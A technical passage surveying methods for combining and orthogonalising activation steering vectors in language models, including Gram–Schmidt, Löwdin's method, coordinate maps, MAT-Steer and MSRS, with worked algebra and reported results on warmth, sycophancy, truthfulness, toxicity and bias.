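Making the vectors perpendicular made a difference of only three problems out of 50 here, which could easily be chance. Where the intervention was applied mattered far more. The version applied to the whole layer's output failed almost completely even though it also preserved length, so growth in length can't be the only cause of collapse. According to Deng, this version fails because it disturbs the MLPs, which hold factual knowledge.

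Perpendicular vectors helped keep the attributes distinct, an effect that can't be measured with maths problems. Deng measured the remaining push along three perpendicular axes a few layers after the intervention. With perpendicular vectors, the values were 0.72, 0.41 and 0.30, roughly in line with the strengths Deng had chosen. When the vectors were not made perpendicular, the values were 1.31, 0.29 and 0.27, so the first direction received about 70% of the total. The text remained grammatical, but one attribute overwhelmed the others. All the numerical results come from one small model and three directions, and Deng leaves open whether length and direction can vary independently.

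### One vector can dominate at equal length

Equal lengths and a modest cosine don't guarantee an even mix of attributes. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, steered a 14-billion-parameter model toward the film directors Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese. They built each vector from 100 film passages, compared with 100 neutral ones, and rescaled it to length 1. The cosine between the two was 0.29. They then mixed them as

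v = (1 − m)·v_Spielberg + m·v_Scorsese

where m is Scorsese's share, and added the result at layers 20 to 38.

A classifier trained to tell the two styles apart labeled the generated scenes as Spielberg with a probability of about 1.0 when the shares were equal, and still 0.97 when Scorsese's share was 75%. The moral tone of the scenes didn't follow the mix either. At a steering strength of 1, it was darkest with 25% Scorsese and about neutral with 100%.

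Sahoo and Shenk suggest that training has already inclined the model toward optimistic stories, which gives the Spielberg vector an advantage. But even when they used the Scorsese vector alone, the classifier gave Spielberg a probability of 0.49, so it couldn't distinguish the two styles. The Scorsese vector may have been weak, or the classifier may have been biased toward Spielberg. The Spielberg vector also dominated at several overall strengths, but this doesn't rule out a weak Scorsese vector, because they changed both vectors' strengths together.

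They also noticed that mixtures produced more predictable text than either vector alone at high strength. Much of this could be because the mixture is a smaller push. Its squared length is

1 − 2m(1 − m)(1 − c)

For equal shares and a cosine of 0.29, the mixture's length is 0.80 instead of 1, so a fair comparison would rescale it to length 1 first. Predictable text also isn't always good, since some of these mixtures produced extremely long run-on sentences at high strength.

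### When to use the plain sum

The plain sum is a reasonable choice when all of the following hold:

1. Each vector works alone, at the layer and strength it will have in the sum.
2. The pushes have similar lengths, and their cosines are near 0 at the layers where they act.
3. Each vector enters at one layer or a few, rather than throughout the model.
4. With all the vectors active, each attribute keeps most of the effect it had alone, and the answers remain accurate and relevant.

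The fourth condition matters most, because the others don't predict success reliably. The sums that Gurgurov and colleagues tested did poorly despite low cosines, and vectors of equal length didn't produce an even mix of Spielberg and Scorsese. The test should also include a plain prompt that asks for the same attributes. Prompting beat the plain sum on average in Gurgurov and colleagues' study, and generally did so for language and conciseness in Kang and colleagues' study.

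Adding vectors at fewer layers may do less damage. The worst damage came from adding them at 12 or more layers, but none of these studies varied only the number of layers. Giving each vector its own layer also looks promising, though only van der Weij and colleagues compared this with merging the vectors, and they didn't tune the two methods equally. None of the studies establishes how large a cosine between vectors is too large.

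Adding vectors has worked most clearly for attributes such as format and length, which a reply can usually satisfy together. Warmth and sycophancy are more closely linked, so success with JSON and brevity gives little reason to expect that adding vectors will make a therapy assistant warm without also making it sycophantic.

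## Making overlapping directions separately adjustable

When steering vectors overlap, simply adding them changes each attribute by the wrong amount. Researchers use "orthogonalising" to mean making the vectors perpendicular to each other, steering along a direction that changes one attribute but not the other, or keeping the original vectors and calculating how much of each to add. These remedies can steer the model quite differently, even with the same two vectors.

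### Three methods on one pair of vectors

The steering vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) each have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding both at strength 1 moves an activation by (1.6, 0.8). The activation's projection on each vector (how far it extends along that vector) rises by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 instead of the intended 1.

The Gram–Schmidt method keeps u₁ and subtracts the part of u₂ that lies along u₁. This leaves u₂ − 0.6u₁ = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. A push along this new vector doesn't change the projection on u₁, but a push of length 1 along u₁ still changes the projection on the original u₂ by 0.6. The result also depends on which vector we keep. If we keep u₂ instead, u₁ becomes (0.8, −0.6) after rescaling.

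Löwdin's symmetric method doesn't require choosing an order. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training models under several constraints, gives the new vectors as the columns of E = S·G^(−1/2), where the columns of S are the original vectors and the Gram matrix G contains their dot products. For two vectors of equal length, the method turns both outward by the same angle until they are perpendicular. *Coherence, superposition, and Löwdin symmetric orthogonalization* (2022) explains that this moves the vectors less than any other way of making them perpendicular. In our example, each vector turns by about 18 degrees. It then has a cosine of 0.95 with its own original and 0.32 with the other original, so some interference with the original directions remains.

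To change only the projection on u₁, we need a push perpendicular to the original u₂. The vector (1, −0.75) works, because its dot product with u₁ is 1 and its dot product with u₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The matching push for u₂ is (0, 1.25). *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) calls such vectors reciprocal, or dual, to the originals. They are not perpendicular to each other, since their cosine is −0.6, the original cosine with its sign reversed. This pair would therefore fail a test that only checks whether the final steering vectors have a cosine of 0, even though each vector changes only the projection it is meant to change.

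**Solving for the strengths jointly.** We can also keep u₁ and u₂ and choose strengths a₁ and a₂ that produce the changes d₁ and d₂ we want in the projections:

d₁ = a₁ + 0.6a₂
d₂ = 0.6a₁ + a₂

To raise both projections by 1, each strength must be 1/1.6 = 0.625. To raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, the strengths must be 2.5 and −2.5. The push is then 2.5(u₁ − u₂) = (1, −2), whose projections onto u₁ and u₂ are 1 and −1.

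The selective pushes give the same answer, since (1, −0.75) − (0, 1.25) is also (1, −2). For K attributes, the equations become d = Ga, so a = G⁻¹d. Solving these equations is more convenient than building selective pushes by hand, because with three or more attributes each push must be perpendicular to all the other vectors.

This calculation can replace part of the search over combinations of strengths. A researcher tunes each vector alone, records the change in projection that works, and then computes the strengths for any combination of vectors. The calculation applies only to vectors at the same layer, and it controls the projections rather than the text.

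### Separating similar traits takes a stronger push

The strengths in the last example grow quickly as two vectors become more alike. For a cosine of c, raising one projection by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes strengths of 1/(1 − c) and −1/(1 − c). The difference u₁ − u₂ has a length of √(2 − 2c). Multiplying the two gives the length of the push:

√(2 − 2c)/(1 − c) = √(2/(1 − c))

Raising one trait's projection by 1 while lowering the other's by 1 requires a steering vector of length √(2/(1 − c)), where c is the cosine between the two trait directions. This length is 1.41 for perpendicular directions, 2.24 for a cosine of 0.6, and 3.92 for a cosine of 0.87. Raising both projections by 1 requires a length of √(2/(1 + c)), which is 1.12 at 0.6 and 1.03 at 0.87. At a cosine of 0.87, separating the traits therefore takes a vector almost four times as long as raising them together. Since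 long steering vectors damage the text, very similar traits may be inseparable in practice even when the algebra has a solution.

Errors in the vectors grow too, because the strengths multiply them. At a cosine of 0.87, the strengths are ±7.7. Suppose each estimated vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the one we would get from unlimited data, which is roughly the stability Braun found with 150 pairs. Each then contains an error of length 0.31. If the two errors are unrelated, together they contribute about 3.4 to a push with a total length of 3.92, so most of the push would be noise. Vectors that are good enough for steering one attribute may therefore be too noisy for separating two similar ones.

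When we want equal and opposite changes, the joint solution and Löwdin's method change only the size of the push. The plain sum with strengths of 1 and −1 is u₁ − u₂, and the joint solution is 2.5 times that. Löwdin's method also pushes along u₁ − u₂, so scaling up the plain difference would give the same result. Gram–Schmidt pushes in a different direction. With u₁ kept intact, it gives (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which raises the first projection by 1 but lowers the second by only 0.2. For unequal targets, such as more warmth with sycophancy held constant, the joint solution also points in a different direction from the plain sum.

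### Perpendicular vectors, dependent behaviour

These methods help only if side effects come from overlap between the vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether the cosine between two directions predicts how much steering one behaviour changes another. In most of its tests, the ordinary cosine explained almost none of the variation in side effects, and significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity. Rescaling the activation space to even out how much activations vary in different directions improved the predictions, but the cosine still explained only about 20% of the variation in two Gemma models and about 16% in a Qwen model.

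Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested the remedies in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in Llama-3 8B and Ministral 8B, and compared them with five modified sets. The modifications included Gram–Schmidt, Löwdin's method, and gentler versions that remove only part of the overlap or only the largest overlaps. A language model rated the replies for each trait from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings from steering a trait up with those from steering it down, so the largest possible difference was 4.

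Steering Llama toward openness with the original vector raised openness by 3.1 and lowered neuroticism by 3.5, so the side effect was larger than the intended effect. With Löwdin's method, openness rose by 2.9 and neuroticism fell by 3.0. Averaged over the five traits, the largest side effect fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral, while the intended effects stayed about the same.

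That is a small benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that side effects have nothing to do with overlap. As the example above shows, Löwdin's vectors are perpendicular to each other, but each still points partly along the others' original vectors. Selective pushes avoid this, but Bhandari and colleagues didn't test them. The steering was also very strong, with many effects near 3 out of a possible 4, which leaves little room to see improvements. A cheerful, curious reply may also sound less neurotic to a rater, whatever the model's internal directions are.

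The researchers also report that replies became less fluent with every modified set. For openness, the fluency scores fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. But the scores for the original vectors came from an earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, so some of the drop could reflect differences between the two experiments. That paper suggests that removing all the overlap weakened its steering because related traits share structure that the model needs for coherent text, and removing this structure takes the vectors outside the model's normal range of activations.

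Overlap sometimes does little harm. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering along a nervousness vector also raised carelessness, a trait with a correlated vector, but only by 18% as much. If steering along each vector alone has side effects that small, leaving the vectors as they are is probably better.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, use "orthogonalise" for a training procedure. They train a linear classifier to recognise a trait and use its weights as the steering vector. For each further trait, they train a classifier on a mixture of normal activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. The shifts don't help identify the new trait, so the classifier should learn to ignore them. Each vector acts at a different layer, so the layers in between transform the shifts before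 they reach the classifier. Gram–Schmidt uses only the original vectors and would not account for that transformation. The procedure still depends on the order in which the vectors are trained, since the first is not adjusted for later ones.

In Llama-3 8B, this gave stronger personality effects than independently trained vectors for the same loss of text quality. The researchers also steered toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism at once. They left the independent vectors out of that comparison because, they report, those vectors made the text incoherent before the traits shifted much. Each reply was at most 20 tokens long, so it is unclear whether the approach works for longer conversations. (Other methods learn their vectors with a penalty on overlap, which the next section covers.)

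### Setting an attribute instead of pushing it

Ogasawara and colleagues propose a method with three parts: a calibrated range of strengths for each vector, a rule that sets an attribute to a chosen level, and a change of coordinates meant to separate the attributes.

They calibrate the range because a vector's effect usually levels off or reverses when the push is too strong. For each vector, they measure the model's average preference for the answer that shows the trait, f(α), over many strengths α. They then choose the interval from A to B that contains 0 and minimises

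½(|min f − f(A)| + |max f − f(B)|) + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A))

The first term is small when the ends of the interval produce the lowest and highest preference. The second is small when the preference rises steeply in between. They set γ, which balances the two terms, to 0.1. For power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the curve flattened below −0.6 and peaked near 0.5. They relabelled these two strengths as −1 and +1, so that the ends of the scale mark the strongest useful steering for every trait. The relabelling also puts 0 at the middle of the interval, so for an interval from −0.8 to 1.3, another of their examples, a setting of 0 applies a strength of 0.25 rather than no steering.

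The rule for setting an attribute replaces the fixed push with one that depends on the activation. Let ā and b̄ be the average activations of the examples with and without the trait. The target for a setting of α is

t(α) = ((1 + α)/2)·ā + ((1 − α)/2)·b̄

and the steered activation is x + (u·(t(α) − x))u. Suppose that ā has a projection of 5 on u and b̄ has a projection of 1. A setting of +1 moves every activation to a projection of 5, whether it started at 3 or at 6, and a setting of 0 moves it to 3. Applying the rule twice has the same effect as applying it once. The cost is that differences between activations along u disappear, which a later section takes up.

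If the vectors overlap, the result depends on the order in which the projections are set. Suppose the vectors are those from the earlier example, the starting point is (0, 0), and the targets are a projection of 1 on u₁ and −1 on u₂. Setting the projection on u₁ first gives (1, 0). Setting the one on u₂ next gives (0.04, −1.28), whose projection on u₁ is only 0.04, so the second step almost completely undoes the first. In the opposite order, the projection on u₁ ends at 1 and the projection on u₂ at −0.04.

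### The coordinate map

To remove this dependence on order, Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains. They write

x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where r is the part of x that is perpendicular to both vectors. For the activation (1, −2), r is 0 and the coordinates are z₁ = 2.5 and z₂ = −2.5. The method computes the coordinates, changes them to the chosen values, and converts back. Changing z₁ leaves z₂ and r alone, so the order no longer matters. The calculation is also cheap, because for two attributes it needs the inverse of only a 2×2 matrix.

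In these coordinates, the axes of the two traits are perpendicular. In the model's own activation space, however, the pushes point the same way as before. Adding δ to z₁ and converting back gives

r + (z₁ + δ)u₁ + z₂u₂ = x + δu₁

which is ordinary steering with the original vector. The paper's appendix confirms this. It writes the change in the activation as x_s − x = QV(z_s − z), where z_s contains the new coordinates and QV is just another way of writing the matrix of original steering vectors. Changing one coordinate by δ therefore adds δ times that attribute's original vector. The map can make a difference only through the amounts it assigns.

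The amounts do differ when the method sets a coordinate, because the coordinate z₁ and the projection on u₁ are different measurements. For (1, −2), z₁ is 2.5 and the projection is 1. The coordinate map measures each attribute with the reciprocal vector and pushes along the original one. The joint solution described earlier swaps the two vectors.

Which is better depends on how the later layers respond. If the model becomes more sycophantic whenever the projection on u₂ rises, adding u₁ causes interference and the selective push is the right correction. If sycophancy depends on z₂ instead, adding u₁ causes no interference, and even the plain sum steers both traits correctly. We can't tell which is the case from the cosine, but we can test it by steering one trait alone and checking whether the other changes.

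### Warmth and sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues tried both an adding and a setting version of their method on warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores are the percentage of two-choice questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy down | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth up | 84.5 | 66.0 |
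| Both, plain sum | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised, adding | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised, setting | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The new methods reduced sycophancy as much as the plain sum did and left warmth 12 to 13 points higher, though still almost 20 points below its starting level. Each warmth question offered a very warm reply and a very cold one, so a score of 43% means the model preferred the very cold reply more often than not.

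The plain sum's effect was close to the total of the separate effects. Warmth steering added 4.5 points on its own and 3.5 points when combined with sycophancy steering. The main problem was that steering sycophancy down lowered warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector was too weak to offset this.

The adding version did better than the plain sum, which is hard to explain because, by the appendix's algebra, adding to a coordinate is the same as adding the original vector. The gain must come from adding different amounts or from using a different operation. The appendix on the warmth data describes removing the projection of one vector onto the other, which would be Gram–Schmidt, but the paper doesn't say exactly how this version worked.

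The researchers tried to keep sycophancy out of the warmth examples. They had language models write 1,000 sets of five replies, ranging from very cold to very warm, with the same facts and degree of agreement within each set. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the replies without seeing their labels and found none that endorsed the user's mistaken belief in the 503 sets where the correct reply had to contradict the user. The sycophancy vector came from an existing dataset, and the researchers don't report a similar check of its examples for warmth. They also didn't fully balance the length of the warmth replies, as the very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in about 80% of sets.

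They attribute the remaining loss to the sycophantic and cold examples staying close together even in the new coordinates. But if sycophantic activations resemble cold ones, it seems that moving away from sycophancy should make the model warmer, and it made the model much colder. A more plausible clue is that few examples are warm but not sycophantic, so steering toward that region may produce activations that rarely occur in the model.

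### Which part of the method helps?

The researchers ran larger tests on pairs of traits from safety evaluations, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Sensitivity is how much one trait's score varies when the other trait's setting changes, so lower is better. Range is how far steering can move the first trait, so higher is better. The table gives averages over strongly overlapping pairs, ten for the Llama 2 multiple-choice tests and six for the others:

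| Measure | Other trait | Adding | Setting | Setting with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, Llama 2 | Varied | 1.51 | 0.98 or 0.36, depending on order | 0.83 |
| Range, Llama 2 | Down | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, Llama 2 | Up | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Range, written replies | Down | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Range, written replies | Up | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Range, Qwen3 8B | Down | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
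| Range, Qwen3 8B | Up | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the multiple-choice tests on Llama 2, most of the improvement came from setting attributes instead of adding vectors. The map increased the range only when the other trait was steered up. It also made the order irrelevant, giving a sensitivity between those of the trait set first (0.98) and the trait set last (0.36). Wealth-seeking and myopia had almost no overlap to remove, with a cosine of just 0.03. Setting still cut the sensitivity of wealth-seeking from 0.57 to 0.23, with or without the map, so orthogonality can't have caused that reduction.

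The written replies, which GPT-5-mini rated from 0 to 10 for each trait, lead to the opposite conclusion. Setting without the map barely changed the ratings, although it had doubled the range in the multiple-choice tests. Setting with the map did slightly better than plain addition, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Ogasawara and colleagues describe the results as roughly similar to the multiple-choice ones. That is true of the comparison between addition and setting with the map, but not of setting without it, and they don't explain the difference.

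On Qwen3 8B, the full method did better than addition when the other trait was steered down, but worse when it was steered up. In the worst case, the range for coordination fell from 1.08 to 0.02. The researchers conclude that their methods mostly carry over to newer models, but these figures are mixed at best.

A last test steered Llama 3.1 8B toward three goals at once: truthful answers, non-toxic text, and unbiased answers to questions about social groups. The scores are again the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer:

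| Method | Truthful | Non-toxic | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Adding, uncalibrated | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Adding, calibrated range | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Setting with the map | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

Calibrating the range prevented most of the damage from adding vectors, but the model still did no better than without steering. Setting the attributes improved all three scores, but the map made each slightly worse. The full method gained 6 to 15.5 points over no steering, similar to the 8.5 to 12 points that Nguyen and colleagues reported for their trained method. We can't rank the two methods, because Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier data split and their unsteered model scored much higher (89.0 instead of 48.1 on toxicity).

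### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

Reducing sycophancy may make a model less responsive to good evidence, as well as less warm. Suppose a patient disagrees with an assistant's advice about a medicine. The assistant shouldn't give in just because the patient insists, but it should change its advice if the patient produces a record of an allergy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can separate these two reactions.

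The model answers a question. If the answer is correct, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. The share of correct answers that the model abandons is its yielding rate. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's own claim. The share of wrong answers that the model corrects is its updating rate. A good method lowers the yielding rate without lowering the updating rate.

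Training against yielding often failed this test. In one case, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions lowered its yielding rate by 33 percentage points, but also lowered its updating rate by 49 to 54 points, so the model had become more stubborn in general. Training for both goals at once reduced the problem without eliminating it.

For each reaction, yielding and updating, Ma and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the change in the activation when the user's follow-up message was added. The two directions overlap considerably, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four datasets. Ma and colleagues then subtracted from each direction its projection on the other original direction, which made each new vector perpendicular to the other reaction's original vector. The selective pushes described earlier use these new directions.

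The steering tests on TruthfulQA covered 36 settings, combining four models, three places to intervene (one layer of the residual stream, 50 attention heads, or 50 MLP neurons) and three goals (less yielding, more updating, or both). A setting counted as selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved for both kinds of evidence. Orthogonalising the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. The count rose from 0 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 3 to 5 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0 to 1 in Qwen3 8B, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B.

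Many of these differences amount to a single changed answer. The researchers divided only 120 test questions into those the model first got right and those it got wrong, so one changed answer moves a rate by 1.2 to 2.6 points. In 7 of the 10 selective settings, at least one of the two required improvements in updating came from a single question. The best result for Gemma came from the original vectors, which lowered yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points.

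The improvement also came entirely from settings that steered a single reaction. Of the 12 that steered both, only one was selective, and it was already selective before orthogonalising. This fits the earlier algebra, in which orthogonalising two equally strong pushes, one to reduce a reaction and one to increase the other, makes the combined push longer but doesn't change its direction.

Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say the gains are modest and depend on the model. They tested steering only on multiple-choice questions, with evidence that always supported the right answer, so the results don't show how a steered model would treat false or unreliable evidence. They estimated the directions using notes that a language model wrote from the correct answers, but ran the final tests with Wikipedia extracts.

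The overlap may be partly an artefact. Both directions come from comparing an activation after a follow-up message with one where there was no follow-up, so both include whatever changes when a user sends any second message. The yielding direction is also averaged over every question the model first answered correctly, including those where it kept its answer. Comparing each message with a neutral follow-up, and separating the cases where the model changed its answer from those where it didn't, would show how much of the overlap comes from the two reactions themselves.

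## Training the vectors and their gates together

The methods in the previous section take the steering vectors as given and correct for their overlap afterwards. Another approach trains all the vectors together, so that each is adjusted for the effects of the others. Training can also determine where each vector is needed. A biased question may need correcting at only one or two words, but steering at a fixed strength shifts every token by the same amount.

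### How MAT-Steer edits one token

MAT-Steer, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, gives each attribute t a steering vector vₜ and a gate:

Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ·h + bₜ), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weights wₜ and the offset bₜ come from training. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a gate near 0 leaves the activation alone and a gate near 1 applies the full vector. With T attributes, the edited activation is

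h′ = h + G₁(h)v₁ + … + G_T(h)v_T

The last step multiplies h′ by ‖h‖/‖h′‖, where the bars stand for a vector's length, so that the activation keeps its original length.

In an example with invented numbers, the word "harmed" in the earlier question about immigration and the job market has the activation (3, 4). The vector against bias is (−2, 1), and the vector for helpfulness is (1, 2). The two vectors are perpendicular.

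1. The bias gate has w = (1, 0) and b = −1. It computes 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88.
2. The helpfulness gate has w = (0, −1) and b = 2. It computes −4 + 2 = −2, and σ(−2) is 0.12.
3. The edit is 0.88 × (−2, 1) + 0.12 × (1, 2) = (−1.64, 1.12), which moves the activation to (1.36, 5.12).
4. This is 5.30 long instead of 5, so rescaling shrinks it to (1.28, 4.83).

For a word like "the", with an activation of (−1, 6), the same gates would be 0.12 and 0.02. The edit would move the activation by about 0.3 units, compared with 2 units for "harmed".

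Rescaling hardly affects the next layer, because RMSNorm removes differences in length. It has more effect further on, because later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and the same output changes a longer activation proportionally less. Rescaling also shrinks or stretches the component perpendicular to all the steering vectors, so MAT-Steer's edit isn't purely a shift along those vectors.

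### What the training rewards

Each attribute needs examples of desirable and undesirable replies. Nguyen and colleagues run the model on these examples and collect the activation of every token at one layer (layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B). Training then adjusts only the steering vectors and gates. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so there are 8,193 numbers to train per attribute.

The total loss, which training tries to make small, has four terms:

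L = L_match + λ_pos L_pos + λ_sparse L_sparse + λ_ortho L_ortho

**Matching.** L_match compares the edited undesirable activations with the desirable ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It scores the similarity of two activations x and y as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), with s = 2, and then computes for each attribute

(average k within the desirable set) + (average k within the edited set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

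The discrepancy is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution, and it detects differences that a comparison of means would miss. Suppose the desirable activations are −1 and 1 and the undesirable ones are both 0. The means are equal, so the CAA vector would be 0, but the discrepancy is 0.80 + 1 − 2 × 0.88 = 0.04. A gated vector can correct a difference in spread, but a fixed one can't because it moves every activation equally.

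**Needless intervention.** L_pos adds up Gₜ(h)² over the desirable activations for each attribute. It discourages the gates from opening where nothing needs fixing.

L_sparse sums Gₜ(h) over the undesirable activations, so a gate opens only where doing so reduces the matching loss enough to offset the penalty. Unlike L_pos, it does not square the gate values, so it penalizes small ones more heavily. A gate of 0.1 adds 0.1 to L_sparse but would add only 0.01 to L_pos. Nguyen and colleagues describe L_sparse as limiting how many vectors act on a token. As written, however, it applies each gate only to examples of that gate's own attribute and never compares two gates on the same token.

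L_ortho adds up the squared cosine similarity of every pair of steering vectors, counting each pair twice. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add 0.72, while a cosine of 0.1 adds only 0.02. The vectors can therefore keep some overlap if it lowers the rest of the loss, whereas closed-form orthogonalisation removes all overlap.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the weights by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on held-out data. The best settings for question answering were 0.9 for both gate penalties and 0.1 for orthogonality, the lowest value above 0. The terms are on different scales, so the weights don't show their relative importance, but raising the orthogonality weight further didn't help.

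The gates learn which tokens to edit from labels that apply to whole replies, so no label marks "harmed" as the biased word. When a dataset pairs one question with a good and a bad answer, the question's tokens have identical activations in both sets because the model reads from left to right. Those pairs therefore provide no signal for opening a gate on the question. But at inference MAT-Steer edits the tokens of the user's query, so it must rely on what the gates learned from answers or from unpaired examples.

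### Results on questions and on written replies

Nguyen and colleagues trained vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, Toxigen for toxicity, and BBQ for social bias. The table compares MAT-Steer on Llama-3.1-8B with some of the alternatives they ran:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
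| Worked examples in the prompt | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers (DPO) | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| LITO, an earlier steering method | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

MAT-Steer also scored highest on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64.36, 60.41 and 62.59. Adding it to a Llama model already fine-tuned with DPO raised all three scores to between 63 and 65, so steering and fine-tuning can complement each other.

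The test of written replies used HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 4 on all five, and the reply with the higher average won. MAT-Steer won 55.82% of comparisons against LITO, 59.75% against ordinary fine-tuning, 67.59% against worked examples in the prompt, and 71.56% against inference-time intervention (ITI), an early steering method.

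These win rates are weak evidence about competing objectives, because a high average can hide a loss on one attribute. The researchers also treated high verbosity and complexity as desirable, so a therapy assistant could win by becoming wordier without becoming more helpful.

The gates seem to separate toxic from harmless text. On 100 toxic sentences from another dataset, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the gates for the other attributes averaged 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, the averages were 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. Steering turned 86% of the toxic sentences neutral.

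It is less clear how much MAT-Steer gains from choosing which tokens to edit. In another comparison, editing every token scored 58.09 on TruthfulQA, while MAT-Steer scored 61.94. The table with these scores is labelled Llama-3.1-8B, but its unsteered scores are those of Qwen2.5-7B, so it may compare results from two different models.

### What orthogonality contributes

Nguyen and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the effect on TruthfulQA:

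| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 |
| Matching loss only | 53.82 |
| Matching and orthogonality | 54.37 |
| Matching and protection of desirable activations | 55.48 |
| Matching and sparsity | 56.73 |
| Everything except protection | 57.37 |
| Everything except sparsity | 58.08 |
| Everything except orthogonality | 59.69 |
| Everything except rescaling | 59.88 |
| Everything | 61.94 |

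Adding the orthogonality constraint raises the score by 0.55 points when MAT-Steer is otherwise trained with only the matching loss, and by 2.25 points when all the other components are present. Without it, MAT-Steer keeps about four fifths of its improvement over the unsteered model. Removing the protection of desirable activations lowers the score by 4.57 points, and removing sparsity lowers it by 3.86. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the 3.86-point drop to protection in their text, but their table shows that it belongs to sparsity. On this benchmark, then, opening the gates in the right places matters more than making the vectors orthogonal.

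That fits how the method works, because two overlapping vectors interfere only on tokens where both gates are open, and the other penalties keep the gates mostly closed. The matching loss also discourages interference by itself, since it applies all the vectors at once and penalises any edit that moves an activation away from the desirable ones.

However, TruthfulQA alone is a poor test of the orthogonality penalty, which is meant to stop one attribute's vector from disturbing the others. The experiment measured only one attribute, so removing the penalty might have hurt results on Toxigen or BBQ more, or hardly at all. The table also has no error ranges. It doesn't give the cosines between the trained vectors either, so we can't tell how much overlap the penalty removed.

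### Sharing some directions and separating the rest

Attributes such as truthfulness and lack of bias may have something useful in common, which would be lost if their directions were entirely separate. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSRS, a method that gives the attributes a set of shared directions as well as separate ones.

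It extends representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which trains the edit

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular vectors of length 1. Rh is how far the activation h extends along each of them, and Wh + b is a trained target for those values. The edit replaces the current values with the targets and does not change the part of the activation perpendicular to the rows of R. If R has the single row (1, 0) and the target for (3, 4) is 5, the result is (5, 4). Ogasawara and colleagues set an attribute with a similar rule, but their target does not depend on the activation.

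MSRS chooses the directions in R with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and ranks them by how much of the set each one accounts for:

1. Average the activations for each attribute, apply SVD to the averages, and keep the top directions until their singular values make up 60% of the total. These are the shared directions.
2. Take the attributes in turn. Remove from each one's activations everything along the shared directions and along the directions of earlier attributes, apply SVD to the remainder, and keep the top directions for that attribute alone. A more complex attribute can receive more directions than a simple one.
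3. Train the edit together with a small network that computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction or group of directions, much like MAT-Steer's gates.

The loss rewards the model's correct answers. It also encourages the network to use only the shared directions and the relevant attribute's directions, and it keeps R close to the directions from SVD.

The second step works like Gram–Schmidt with several directions per attribute, so the result depends on the order of the attributes. The first step uses averages of the activations themselves, although Jiang and colleagues describe them elsewhere as differences. Activations for any two kinds of text have a lot in common, so the shared directions may reflect what all text shares more than what the attributes share.

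Jiang and colleagues trained truthfulness with bias, and instruction-following with refusal of harmful requests. These are their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

| Method | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Instruction-following | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| CAA | 47.6 | 62.9 | 29 | 49.3 |
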